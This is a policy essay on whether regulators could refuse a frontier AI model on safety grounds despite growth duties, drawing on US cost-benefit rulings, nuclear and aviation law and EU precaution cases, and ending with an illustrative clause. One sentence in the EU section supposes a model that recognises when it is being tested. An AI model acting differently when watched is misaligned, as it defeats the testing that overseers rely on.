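American courts have reviewed cost-benefit reasoning by regulators for decades. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all asbestos products, after ten years of work and a review of more than 100 studies. It expected the ban to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. It estimated the cost at $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million per life saved.

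The Toxic Substances Control Act then required EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection against an unreasonable risk. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban. The court accepted that asbestos causes cancer, but held that EPA had a heavier burden when it banned a product than when it restricted one. EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, calculating the costs and benefits of each, instead of comparing a ban only with taking no further action.

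The Fifth Circuit also looked at individual products. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43–76 million each, and banning asbestos shingles would cost at least $23 million to save a third of a life. EPA replied that the ban would save more people after the 13 years its calculation covered, and that it had listed these later lives as "unquantified benefits". The court accepted that such benefits could decide a close case, but not that they could justify a ban regardless of cost.

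Banning asbestos brakes accounted for more than two-thirds of the lives the rule was expected to save, at a fairly low cost per life, and the judges said they would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban. They overturned it because EPA had not studied whether drivers of older cars would have more fatal crashes with asbestos-free brakes. Once a company produced credible evidence that the substitutes were dangerous, the agency had to compare that danger with the danger of asbestos.

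A regulator that refused a frontier model under a law like this would struggle to defend the decision in court. EPA lost even though it had 100 studies of a substance already known to kill people, and an AI regulator might have only the results of ten days' testing. The regulator would have to show that monitoring, restricted access or a staged release would not be enough. It could not quantify most of the benefit of refusal, because nobody can say how many lives it would save. The developer could also present evidence that customers would turn to a downloadable model with weaker safeguards.

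The ruling seems to have changed what officials did as well as what they had to prove. Rothschild (2024) writes that after 1991 EPA never again tried to use its authority under the Act to ban a chemical, and that many people came to regard the law as a dead letter. Budgets and politics may have contributed, but EPA also had good reason not to start another ban after spending ten years on one and losing most of it.

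### What Congress changed in 2016

Congress removed the words "least burdensome" in 2016. EPA now decides whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough to eliminate the unreasonable risk. EPA still considers costs when choosing between restrictions, and it must publish their likely effects on the economy, small businesses and innovation. It can exempt a use for a limited time if the restriction would seriously disrupt the national economy or national security.

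The amended rules for new chemicals are a closer match for a new AI model. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before starting production and cannot start until EPA decides. If there is too little information to judge the risk, EPA must issue an order that limits the chemical as far as protection requires. If EPA misses the deadline, the company normally gets its fee back but not an approval. Under a similar law for AI, the gaps in the evidence on the doubtful model would themselves justify restrictions, and the model's commercial value would not affect the finding of risk.

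Judges can still overturn EPA's bans under the amended law. On 15 September 2026 the same appeals court struck down a 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a toxic solvent. *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026) reports that the rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses, and that the judges rejected its legal and evidential basis. They also struck down the finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk, according to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026).

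Two months later, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), the Fifth Circuit left a new asbestos ban in place, but only because none of the challengers could show the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue. The court therefore did not rule on whether EPA's evidence was good enough. Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that this was still the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive a challenge on appeal.

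### When "consider" means "calculate"

American courts can enforce a duty to consider economic effects much more strictly than English courts are likely to enforce the growth duty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must consider the effect of its rules on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". In 2010 it adopted a rule that helped shareholders nominate company directors if they had held at least 3% of the votes for three years.

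Business groups sued, and another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011). The judges held that the SEC had to determine the rule's economic consequences "as best it can". They found that it had framed costs and benefits inconsistently, failed to quantify certain costs or explain why it couldn't, and left its predictions unsupported. It was the third time since 2005 that the court had faulted the SEC's economic analysis.

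The D.C. Circuit examined the quality of the analysis, whereas an English court would mostly have left the weighing to the regulator. Some legal scholars thought the D.C. Circuit had gone too far. If an American legislature gave an AI regulator a duty to consider growth, a developer might win by finding flaws in the regulator's economics, even if the evidence of danger was sound. The regulator could then try again with a better analysis, but the model might be on sale in the meantime.

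A regulator may have to consider cost even where the law does not mention it. The Clean Air Act told EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary". EPA decided that it was, because the emissions endangered health and plants could reduce them, and said that cost was irrelevant to that initial decision. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, reasoning that nobody would call it appropriate to spend billions of dollars for a few dollars' worth of benefits. EPA had to consider cost before deciding to regulate, though it did not have to put a monetary value on every effect.

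The result of EPA's cost-benefit analysis depended on which benefits officials counted. The rule would cost power plants $9.6 billion a year, about 2,000 times the $4–6 million in benefits that EPA could quantify from lower toxic emissions. But the same equipment would also remove soot and other pollutants, which raised the quantified benefits to $37–90 billion, well above the cost. Justice Kagan, dissenting, emphasised these broader benefits, including up to 11,000 fewer early deaths a year, and argued that EPA had considered cost repeatedly at later stages.

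An American law that let officials block an AI model when "appropriate" would probably require them to consider the benefits lost by blocking it. They would also have to choose which dangers to count. If they refused a model because it might help someone make a pathogen, the delay might also prevent some cyberattacks, and counting those could reverse the result. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act uses almost the same phrase, but American rulings do not bind European judges.

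A rule can survive even if the agency did not consider its cost. In June 2026, a federal court refused to let the EPA abandon strict limits on soot, although the agency argued that its previous leaders had acted unreasonably by ignoring the costs to business (Daly, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule*).

### General rules and single refusals

American presidents have also required cost-benefit analysis by executive order. Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to regulate only if they conclude that the benefits justify the costs. Agencies send significant rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which can ask for changes. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) shows that these reviews were continuing in July 2026. The most demanding analysis applies mainly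 to rules that would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year.

President Trump extended this review to previously exempt regulators, such as the SEC. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) explains their new obligations. Sidley's *OMB’s Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes a memorandum from his administration meant to speed up the review of deregulatory measures, so relaxing a safety standard may be quicker than introducing one.

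Order 12866 covers agency statements of "general applicability and future effect". A safety standard for all frontier models would fit that description, but a decision to refuse one model would not. The Commerce Department could therefore order a developer to withdraw a product worth billions without the analysis it would need for a rule costing $100 million a year. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was a decision of this kind, about a single company. A cost-benefit test could still influence a refusal through the standard officials apply, and a court might ask about costs if the statute required them to be considered.

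The discount rate in Circular A-4, OIRA's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, can also change the threshold. The 2003 version set annual discount rates of 3% and 7% for future effects. A 2023 revision cut the main rate to 2%, but the Trump administration withdrew that revision. Suppose the £1 trillion disaster would happen in 30 years and the £2 billion benefit would arrive now. At 2%, the disaster counts as a loss of £552 billion today and the break-even probability is about 0.4%. At 7%, it counts as £131 billion and the break-even probability is about 1.5%. Moving from 2% to 7% raises the threshold about fourfold, far more than a weight of 1.5 on growth would. The rate would make little difference if the disaster were only a year away.

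Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the administration had not withdrawn a similar update to the guidance on federal spending. An agency could therefore discount the future differently when spending money than when writing a rule.

*Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI*, written in 2024, concludes that cost-benefit analysis probably would not stop a rule on frontier AI. Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule, and they withdraw only about 6% of rules during OIRA's review. Around 30% of rules challenged in court fail, but mostly for reasons other than the cost-benefit analysis. The paper acknowledges that its conclusions are uncertain. Since it was written, the Supreme Court has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and an administration that dislikes AI regulation has taken control of the review. Political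 will still seems more important than the analysis, since a president who wanted the rule could tell OIRA to let it through.

### Putting a price on frontier AI

Researchers have begun to estimate some of the numbers a cost-benefit test would need. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page lists three such studies from 2026, on the worldwide damage from cybercrime, AI-assisted computer worms that destroy data, and attacks on the American power grid. In the grid study, van der Merwe calculates that an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to be catastrophic. That is around 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

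The record of past attacks gives officials a reason to put a low probability on that particular disaster. But people carried out most of those attacks without help from a frontier model, so the record is a weak guide to what attackers could do with one. Studies of past attacks are probably more useful for showing which steps an attacker would have to complete, because testers can then check whether a model helps with each step.

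Estimates of the cost of AI regulation are more precise but mostly concern other rules. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the free-market think tank AEI, describes how California's economists estimated the cost of requiring businesses to assess risks. They assumed 120 hours of work per business at $56.40 an hour, or about $6,800. The total was $89 million in the first year if a quarter of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law had to comply, and $177 million if half did. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* cites an official warning that another bill might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

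These figures do not show the cost of refusing a frontier model. Only a few companies build such models, so their paperwork would be cheap by comparison, and AI may soon do much of it. The main cost of a refusal would be the value customers would lose, which depends on what else they could buy. That value is hard to predict before release, and the developer, which knows the most about the product, has an interest in exaggerating it.

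### The case for doing the sums

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis argue that regulators make trade-offs whether or not they write them down. In *Michigan*, the Supreme Court quoted Justice Breyer's point that wasteful spending on one problem can leave less for other, possibly more serious ones. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 for the government, describes the circular as a framework that has lasted through several administrations. Presidents who disagreed about how much to regulate all found some use for it.

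Cost-benefit analysis can also support stricter regulation. In 1985 the EPA found that the benefits of removing most of the lead from petrol would far exceed the costs. The Reagan administration, which generally wanted less regulation, then cut the permitted amount by about 90%. A similar analysis could support a refusal that officials with a growth mandate might otherwise be afraid to make, because they could show ministers that its benefits exceeded its costs.

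Some people use the same method to argue against AI regulation. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who sees "an overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks" because regulation would slow a technology with extraordinary benefits. Critics of regulation rightly add that officials must discount a distant threat by how unlikely it is, but that requires an estimate of its probability. A one-in-1,000 chance of losing £1 trillion is still worth £1 billion to avoid. Anyone who calls the risk negligible needs an argument that its probability is well below the break-even level, and a lack of proof that the danger exists does not provide one.

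A cost-benefit test gives much less guidance if the possible loss is human extinction. Some people would put no finite price on extinction, in which case any chance of it would justify refusal. Others would use a very large figure, and their choice of figure would determine the answer. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, even Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of cost-benefit analysis who once ran OIRA, does not recommend it where there is a risk of catastrophe. He asks only that regulators achieve their aim at the lowest cost. For the doubtful model, officials would first need to know how much risk the government would accept. They would then choose the cheapest measure that kept the risk below that level, and refuse the model only if nothing milder could do so.

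## How can a law make safety outrank growth?

Even after a government decides how much danger it will accept, officials need to know what to do when that limit would keep a valuable product off the market. Legislators have tried at least five ways of telling them: ranking a regulator's aims, giving safety an express priority, setting a minimum level of safety that applies regardless of cost, exempting some decisions from a growth duty, and reducing a regulator's role in promoting its industry. These approaches would not all treat the doubtful model from the first section the same way, although each sounds as if it puts safety first.

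### Ranked objectives

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* gave Britain's two main financial regulators a secondary objective of growth and competitiveness. The Prudential Regulation Authority must pursue it "so far as reasonably possible", but only while acting "in a way that advances its objectives", which include the safety and soundness of banks. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Our secondary objective* describes a similar arrangement, in which the regulator advances growth as it works towards its primary aims.

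The PRA is not allowed to adopt a measure that would help growth but make banks less sound. But this leaves many disputes open. Suppose the PRA could make banks hold either £10 or £12 of capital for every £100 they lend. Both rules would make banks safer than no rule, so the PRA could arguably choose £10 for the sake of growth. An AI regulator with ranked objectives could likewise reason that ten and sixty days of testing both advance safety, and choose ten because customers would get the model sooner.

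The regulators must also pursue growth "subject to aligning with relevant international standards". Banking has detailed international standards, although the PRA postponed one set by a year, partly for the sake of competitiveness. Governments have not yet agreed on anything comparable for frontier AI.

### An express priority

Section 70 of the *Transport Act 2000* is blunter. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates British airspace, must maintain "a high standard of safety" in air traffic services, and "that duty is to have priority" over other aims, including efficient use of airspace, the needs of aircraft owners, environmental guidance and national security. If those aims conflict with each other, the CAA may apply them as it thinks reasonable, but it may not trade safety against them. It would have to reject a new flight path that greatly reduced airlines' fuel costs but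 left controllers too little time to keep aircraft apart.

The clause that gives safety priority does not mention a later subsection, which requires the CAA to impose "the minimum restrictions" on air traffic providers that are consistent with its functions. A provider could therefore argue that minimising restrictions ranks equally with safety. The argument would probably fail, because keeping flights safe is one of those functions. But the drafters could have prevented the argument by giving safety priority over every other duty instead of listing some of them. An AI law with a similar list could easily omit the growth duty, because that duty is in a different Act.

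### A minimum that cost cannot lower

American nuclear law requires reactors to provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a rule that it would normally order changes to licensed reactors only if the extra safety justified the cost. The rule exempted changes needed for adequate protection, but the commission said it would take cost into account if it ever considered a stricter definition of adequate protection.

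In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. It read the law as having two levels. The NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it, both "regardless of costs". Once a reactor meets that level, the NRC may order further improvements and use cost-benefit analysis to choose them. The judges quoted an earlier decision in which the regulators had reasoned that a reactor "is no safer because it is needed".

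One of the three judges thought the court had gone further than the case required, since both sides agreed on what the adequate protection standard meant. The NRC settled the point the following year with a new rule that excluded costs from "ensuring, defining, or redefining adequate protection". The rule survived another challenge, according to the NRC.

The D.C. Circuit also relied on a 1961 case in which trade unions feared that regulators would find it hard to refuse to let a reactor operate once its owner had paid to build it. The Supreme Court answered that the company was building at its own risk. AI developers have likewise already paid to train a model when they seek to release it, and under the same principle they could not use that expense as an argument for approval.

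The Clean Air Act has a similar minimum. EPA must set air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc* (2001), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that EPA could not consider the cost of meeting these standards when setting them. The challengers argued that expensive standards can themselves damage health, for example by closing factories and impoverishing the workers. The court accepted this but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, for instance by allowing some polluters more time. Cost could therefore affect how and when the country met a standard, but not the standard itself.

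A legislature that wants to keep growth out of a safety decision should say so expressly, because it would be risky to rely on courts to infer the ban. In *Whitman*, the justices inferred a ban on considering cost from the wording and from the many places where the Act does mention cost. In *Michigan*, the court later found a duty to consider cost in another part of the same Act. Sunstein (2001), in *Regulating Risks after ATA*, concludes that lower courts let agencies consider costs unless Congress has expressly decided otherwise.

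### Exempting safety decisions

The growth duty in the *Deregulation Act 2015* applies only to functions that ministers list, so ministers can leave some out. *The Economic Growth (Regulatory Functions) Order 2017* excludes "any regulatory function exercisable under an Act to make subordinate legislation", meaning rules with the force of law. A regulator with such a power need not consider growth when it writes a general safety rule, but has to consider it when applying the rule to a particular company. A frontier AI regulator under this arrangement could set the safety standard without considering growth, but would have to consider it each time it refused a company approval.

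When ministers extended the growth duty to Ofcom in 2024, the order dealt with Ofcom's online safety work in separate wording that was to lapse after 5 April 2026. This wording was apparently a temporary exemption, since the order lists regulators "other than" certain functions. If so, Ofcom could enforce the online safety law for almost two years without considering growth, and the exemption then ended without any further decision by Parliament. An exemption for frontier AI would be more secure if it were written into an Act.

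Exempt officials have no duty to weigh growth when it conflicts with safety. Whether they are still allowed to weigh it depends on their other purposes. If their Act mentions only safety, a court might well find growth irrelevant. People would also argue about which decisions are exempt. A developer could claim, for instance, that a demand for another month of tests was about timing, not safety.

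### Taking promotion away

Congress gave the promotion of nuclear power to a separate agency in 1974. Its 1996 change for aviation, often described as similar, was much smaller.

From 1958 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to promote aviation as well as keep it safe. Lunken's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?* traces the change to this dual mandate to the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida in May 1996, after which critics accused the FAA of letting cost-cutting affect safety. The transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked for a single mission, "safety and only safety".

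That October the U.S. Congress passed a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate", which added safety and security to the FAA's aims "as the highest priorities in air commerce". It removed the word "promoting" from a phrase about promoting, encouraging and developing aviation, but kept "encouraging" and did not give the promotional work to anyone else. In the U.S. Code (2011), the safety and security aim is the first item in a list of matters that the FAA "shall consider". The wording plainly favours safety over encouraging aviation, but it reads more like a strong have-regard duty than a ban on approving anything unsafe.

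Congress supposedly ended the FAA's dual mandate, to promote aviation and to keep it safe, two decades before the agency certified the Boeing 737 MAX. One senator told Congress that safety would now be the FAA's sole mission, but the negotiators who wrote the final text disagreed. They reported that they did not intend "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions" and wanted to address "public perceptions" of a conflict. FAA staff who read that had little reason to change what they approved. The Reason Foundation's *Fixing FAA's air traffic control safety conflict* points out that the agency still promotes commercial space travel while regulating it.

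### Public health in the EU courts

EU case law requires public health to take precedence over economic considerations, even where a law does not rank its aims. The EU's Court of First Instance set out this priority in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002). It held that the authorities could withdraw a medicine without proving that it was harmful or useless, provided they had solid evidence that raised reasonable doubts.

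The drug companies nevertheless won, because the court found no new scientific data to justify the Commission's order withdrawing several appetite suppressants. The Commission had issued the order after experts adopted a stricter view of how well such drugs should work. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, decided the same year, the court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists were still unsure how far it spread resistance to humans. It added that a purely hypothetical risk would not have been enough to justify the ban.

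Health therefore outranks profit in EU law once the danger has some scientific basis. If a developer complained that recalling its model would cost billions, the Commission could cite this principle. The developer could cite *Artegodan* if the AI Office had accepted the model's ten days of outside testing and later reversed that decision without new evidence. Discovering that the model could recognise when it was being tested would probably count as new evidence.

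### How growth can return

None of these methods fully prevents economic aims from influencing safety decisions indirectly. The table rates how well each one blocks three common routes for this influence.

| Method | Redefining "safe enough" | Deadlines | Ministers' steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked objectives | Weak, if any gain in safety will do | Weak | Weak, since the law invites advice on growth |
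| Express priority | Weak, since "high" is undefined | Fairly strong if the priority covers deadlines | Fairly strong if it covers steers |
| Minimum condition | Strong in law, but hard to police | Fairly strong, since approval still needs a finding of safety | Fairly strong |
| Exemption | Fairly strong if the Act mentions only safety | Weak | Weak if ministers can end the exemption |
| Separate promoter | Depends on the remaining mandate | Weak | Moderate |

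The D.C. Circuit knew that the NRC meant to consider cost when defining adequate protection, because the NRC had said so in writing. In *Whitman*, the challengers suspected EPA of secretly considering costs, and the U.S. Supreme Court replied that proof of this would be grounds for striking down the standards. But such proof would be hard to find without a written admission. Ozone may do some harm at any concentration above zero, so EPA has to use its judgement to pick a limit, and costs could influence that judgement without anyone outside the agency knowing. Officials assessing a frontier model could likewise quietly favour the lower expert estimates of its risk.

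A law that gives priority to safety can also include procedures that could slow or weaken new safety rules, even though the agency's purpose stays the same. The report by the 1996 negotiators describes two such procedures for the FAA: an 18-month limit to finish a proposed rule, and a review by the transportation secretary of rules likely to cost $50 million or more a year.

The 2023 Act lets ministers influence financial regulators openly, through Treasury recommendations on how the FCA should pursue growth. In aviation, environmental guidance from ministers ranks below safety. In its *Air navigation guidance 2026* (2026), the UK government accordingly mentions the "overriding need" for a high standard of safety, although it also asks the CAA to "balance these factors" as section 70 provides. A minister can also take over some airspace decisions, according to the CAA's *Legislative framework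 to airspace change*. Section 70 places its duty on the CAA, so an AI law with a similar arrangement should state that the minister has the same duty.

Requiring developers to prove that their models are safe gives safety some protection against budget cuts, though no wording in a mandate protects the regulator's budget itself. Suppose ministers cut the number of testers from 40 to 20. More doubtful models will go on sale if the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, whereas more will have to wait if the developer must prove that it is safe. Developers facing those delays will have a reason to ask ministers to restore the funding. The protection is lost if the remaining staff start to accept developers' evidence without checking it.

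Performance reports on growth may draw a regulator's effort away from safety. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2023* requires each regulator to make two reports to the Treasury on how it has advanced the growth objective. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring equally prominent reports on incidents and on approvals that the regulator later reversed.

### A clause for frontier AI

The following clause combines several of these methods. It is the author's own illustration and does not come from any bill.

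> (1) A developer must not release a frontier model without the regulator's approval.
>
> (2) The regulator must refuse approval unless the developer shows that the release meets the safety condition.
>
> (3) A release meets the safety condition if its risk of causing catastrophic harm is no higher than the limit Parliament has approved.
>
> (4) In deciding whether a release meets the condition, the regulator must not consider economic growth, competitiveness, or the money anyone has spent or hopes to earn.
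>
> (5) If several forms of release meet the condition, the regulator must approve the one it thinks best for economic growth in the medium to long term.
>
> (6) The regulator must publish its reasons for each decision, including any serious doubts its testers recorded and any request from a minister. It may leave out details that would help someone cause harm.
>
> (7) This section has priority over every other duty, deadline, direction and steer. The regulator's silence is not approval.
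>
> (8) A minister who takes over a decision has the same duties as the regulator.

A real Act would also have to define "frontier model", "release" and "catastrophic harm", and say how developers could appeal.

Subsection (5) gives growth a real but limited role. The NRC's 1985 rule similarly let the agency consider cost when choosing "among various acceptable alternatives" for removing an undue risk, and the D.C. Circuit objected to a different part of the rule. Suppose Parliament has set the limit at one chance in 10,000 a year, a disaster would cost £1 trillion, and the regulator is considering three forms of release. All the figures are invented and cover one year.

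| Form of release | Chance of disaster | Benefit | Expected loss | Benefit minus loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 1 in 1,000 | £2 billion | £1 billion | £1 billion |
| Monitored access | 1 in 20,000 | £1 billion | £50 million | £950 million |
| 300 vetted customers | 1 in 100,000 | £200 million | £10 million | £190 million |

A pure cost-benefit test would narrowly favour opening the model to everyone. The clause rules that out because the risk is ten times the limit. The regulator must then approve monitored access, which is worth five times as much to the economy as the trial with vetted customers. Officials with only a safety aim might have chosen the trial or refused altogether, so the growth aim prevents a false refusal in this case.

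After ten days of testing, the developer of the doubtful model could not show that a full release met the condition. It might be able to show that a small trial met it, and the regulator would then have to allow the trial.

Subsection (3) would let Parliament consider the benefits of AI when it approved the limit, much as Fingleton wants ministers to do for nuclear power. This departs from the American cases, which exclude cost from both setting and applying the minimum. It seems hard to choose an acceptable level of risk without some idea of what people get in return.

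### Would it stop all risk-taking?

Judges have read safety requirements as allowing some risk. They were answering objections similar to one that AI developers could raise, that nobody can prove a model harmless, so a regulator that puts safety strictly first would never approve one. In the nuclear case, the D.C. Circuit held that adequate protection would almost certainly not mean "zero risk". Justice Breyer made the same point in *Whitman*, observing that people call football equipment safe even though they would not accept the same level of risk from drinking water.

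Industries can also adapt better than they expect. In 1970 a senator warned that strict limits on car emissions could force the industry out of existence. Manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter, which greatly reduced emissions without the economic disaster some had feared. This is only one example, and the inventions a law relies on will sometimes fail to arrive.

A better version of the objection is that a regulator that demanded statistical certainty might have to refuse every frontier model in every form. As the arithmetic in the previous section showed, even 1,000 tests without a failure may not satisfy a developer's burden of proof. Resources' *Clean Air*, an article on the *Whitman* ruling, asks how disproportionate a burden the public is willing to bear for clean air. The same question could be asked about AI, where evidence of safety is much weaker.

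Parliament could avoid this by setting a higher limit, or by letting the regulator accept a well-argued safety case that rests partly on expert judgement. Either would let through some models that a stricter regulator would have stopped. The clause would still cause some false refusals, which seem acceptable only when the harms at stake are both enormous and irreversible. For biased outputs or ordinary software faults, a regulator can reasonably weigh harms against benefits.

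Refusing a model can also create dangers, for example if customers switch to a less safe one. Breyer thought the EPA could consider whether a rule "promotes safety overall", and subsection (4) would allow this too, because it excludes money and growth but not other risks to people. Developers would certainly use this argument, so the regulator should ask for evidence that customers would switch.

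### Would it only move the dispute?

Another objection is that people who want faster approvals would stop arguing about growth and start arguing about what counts as safe. They probably would, as the NRC's 1985 rule suggests.

But Parliament would debate the limit in public, probably before anyone knew which company's model would come close to it. Officials judging a model a week before its launch could not raise the limit to suit the developer. They could still underestimate the risk, which no wording can fully prevent, but they would have to publish their testers' doubts alongside their own conclusion. A court, a journalist or a parliamentary committee could then compare the two.

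A later government could raise the limit or repeal the clause, but it would need a vote in Parliament. Ministers can replace a regulator's chair or give the regulator new guidance without a vote.
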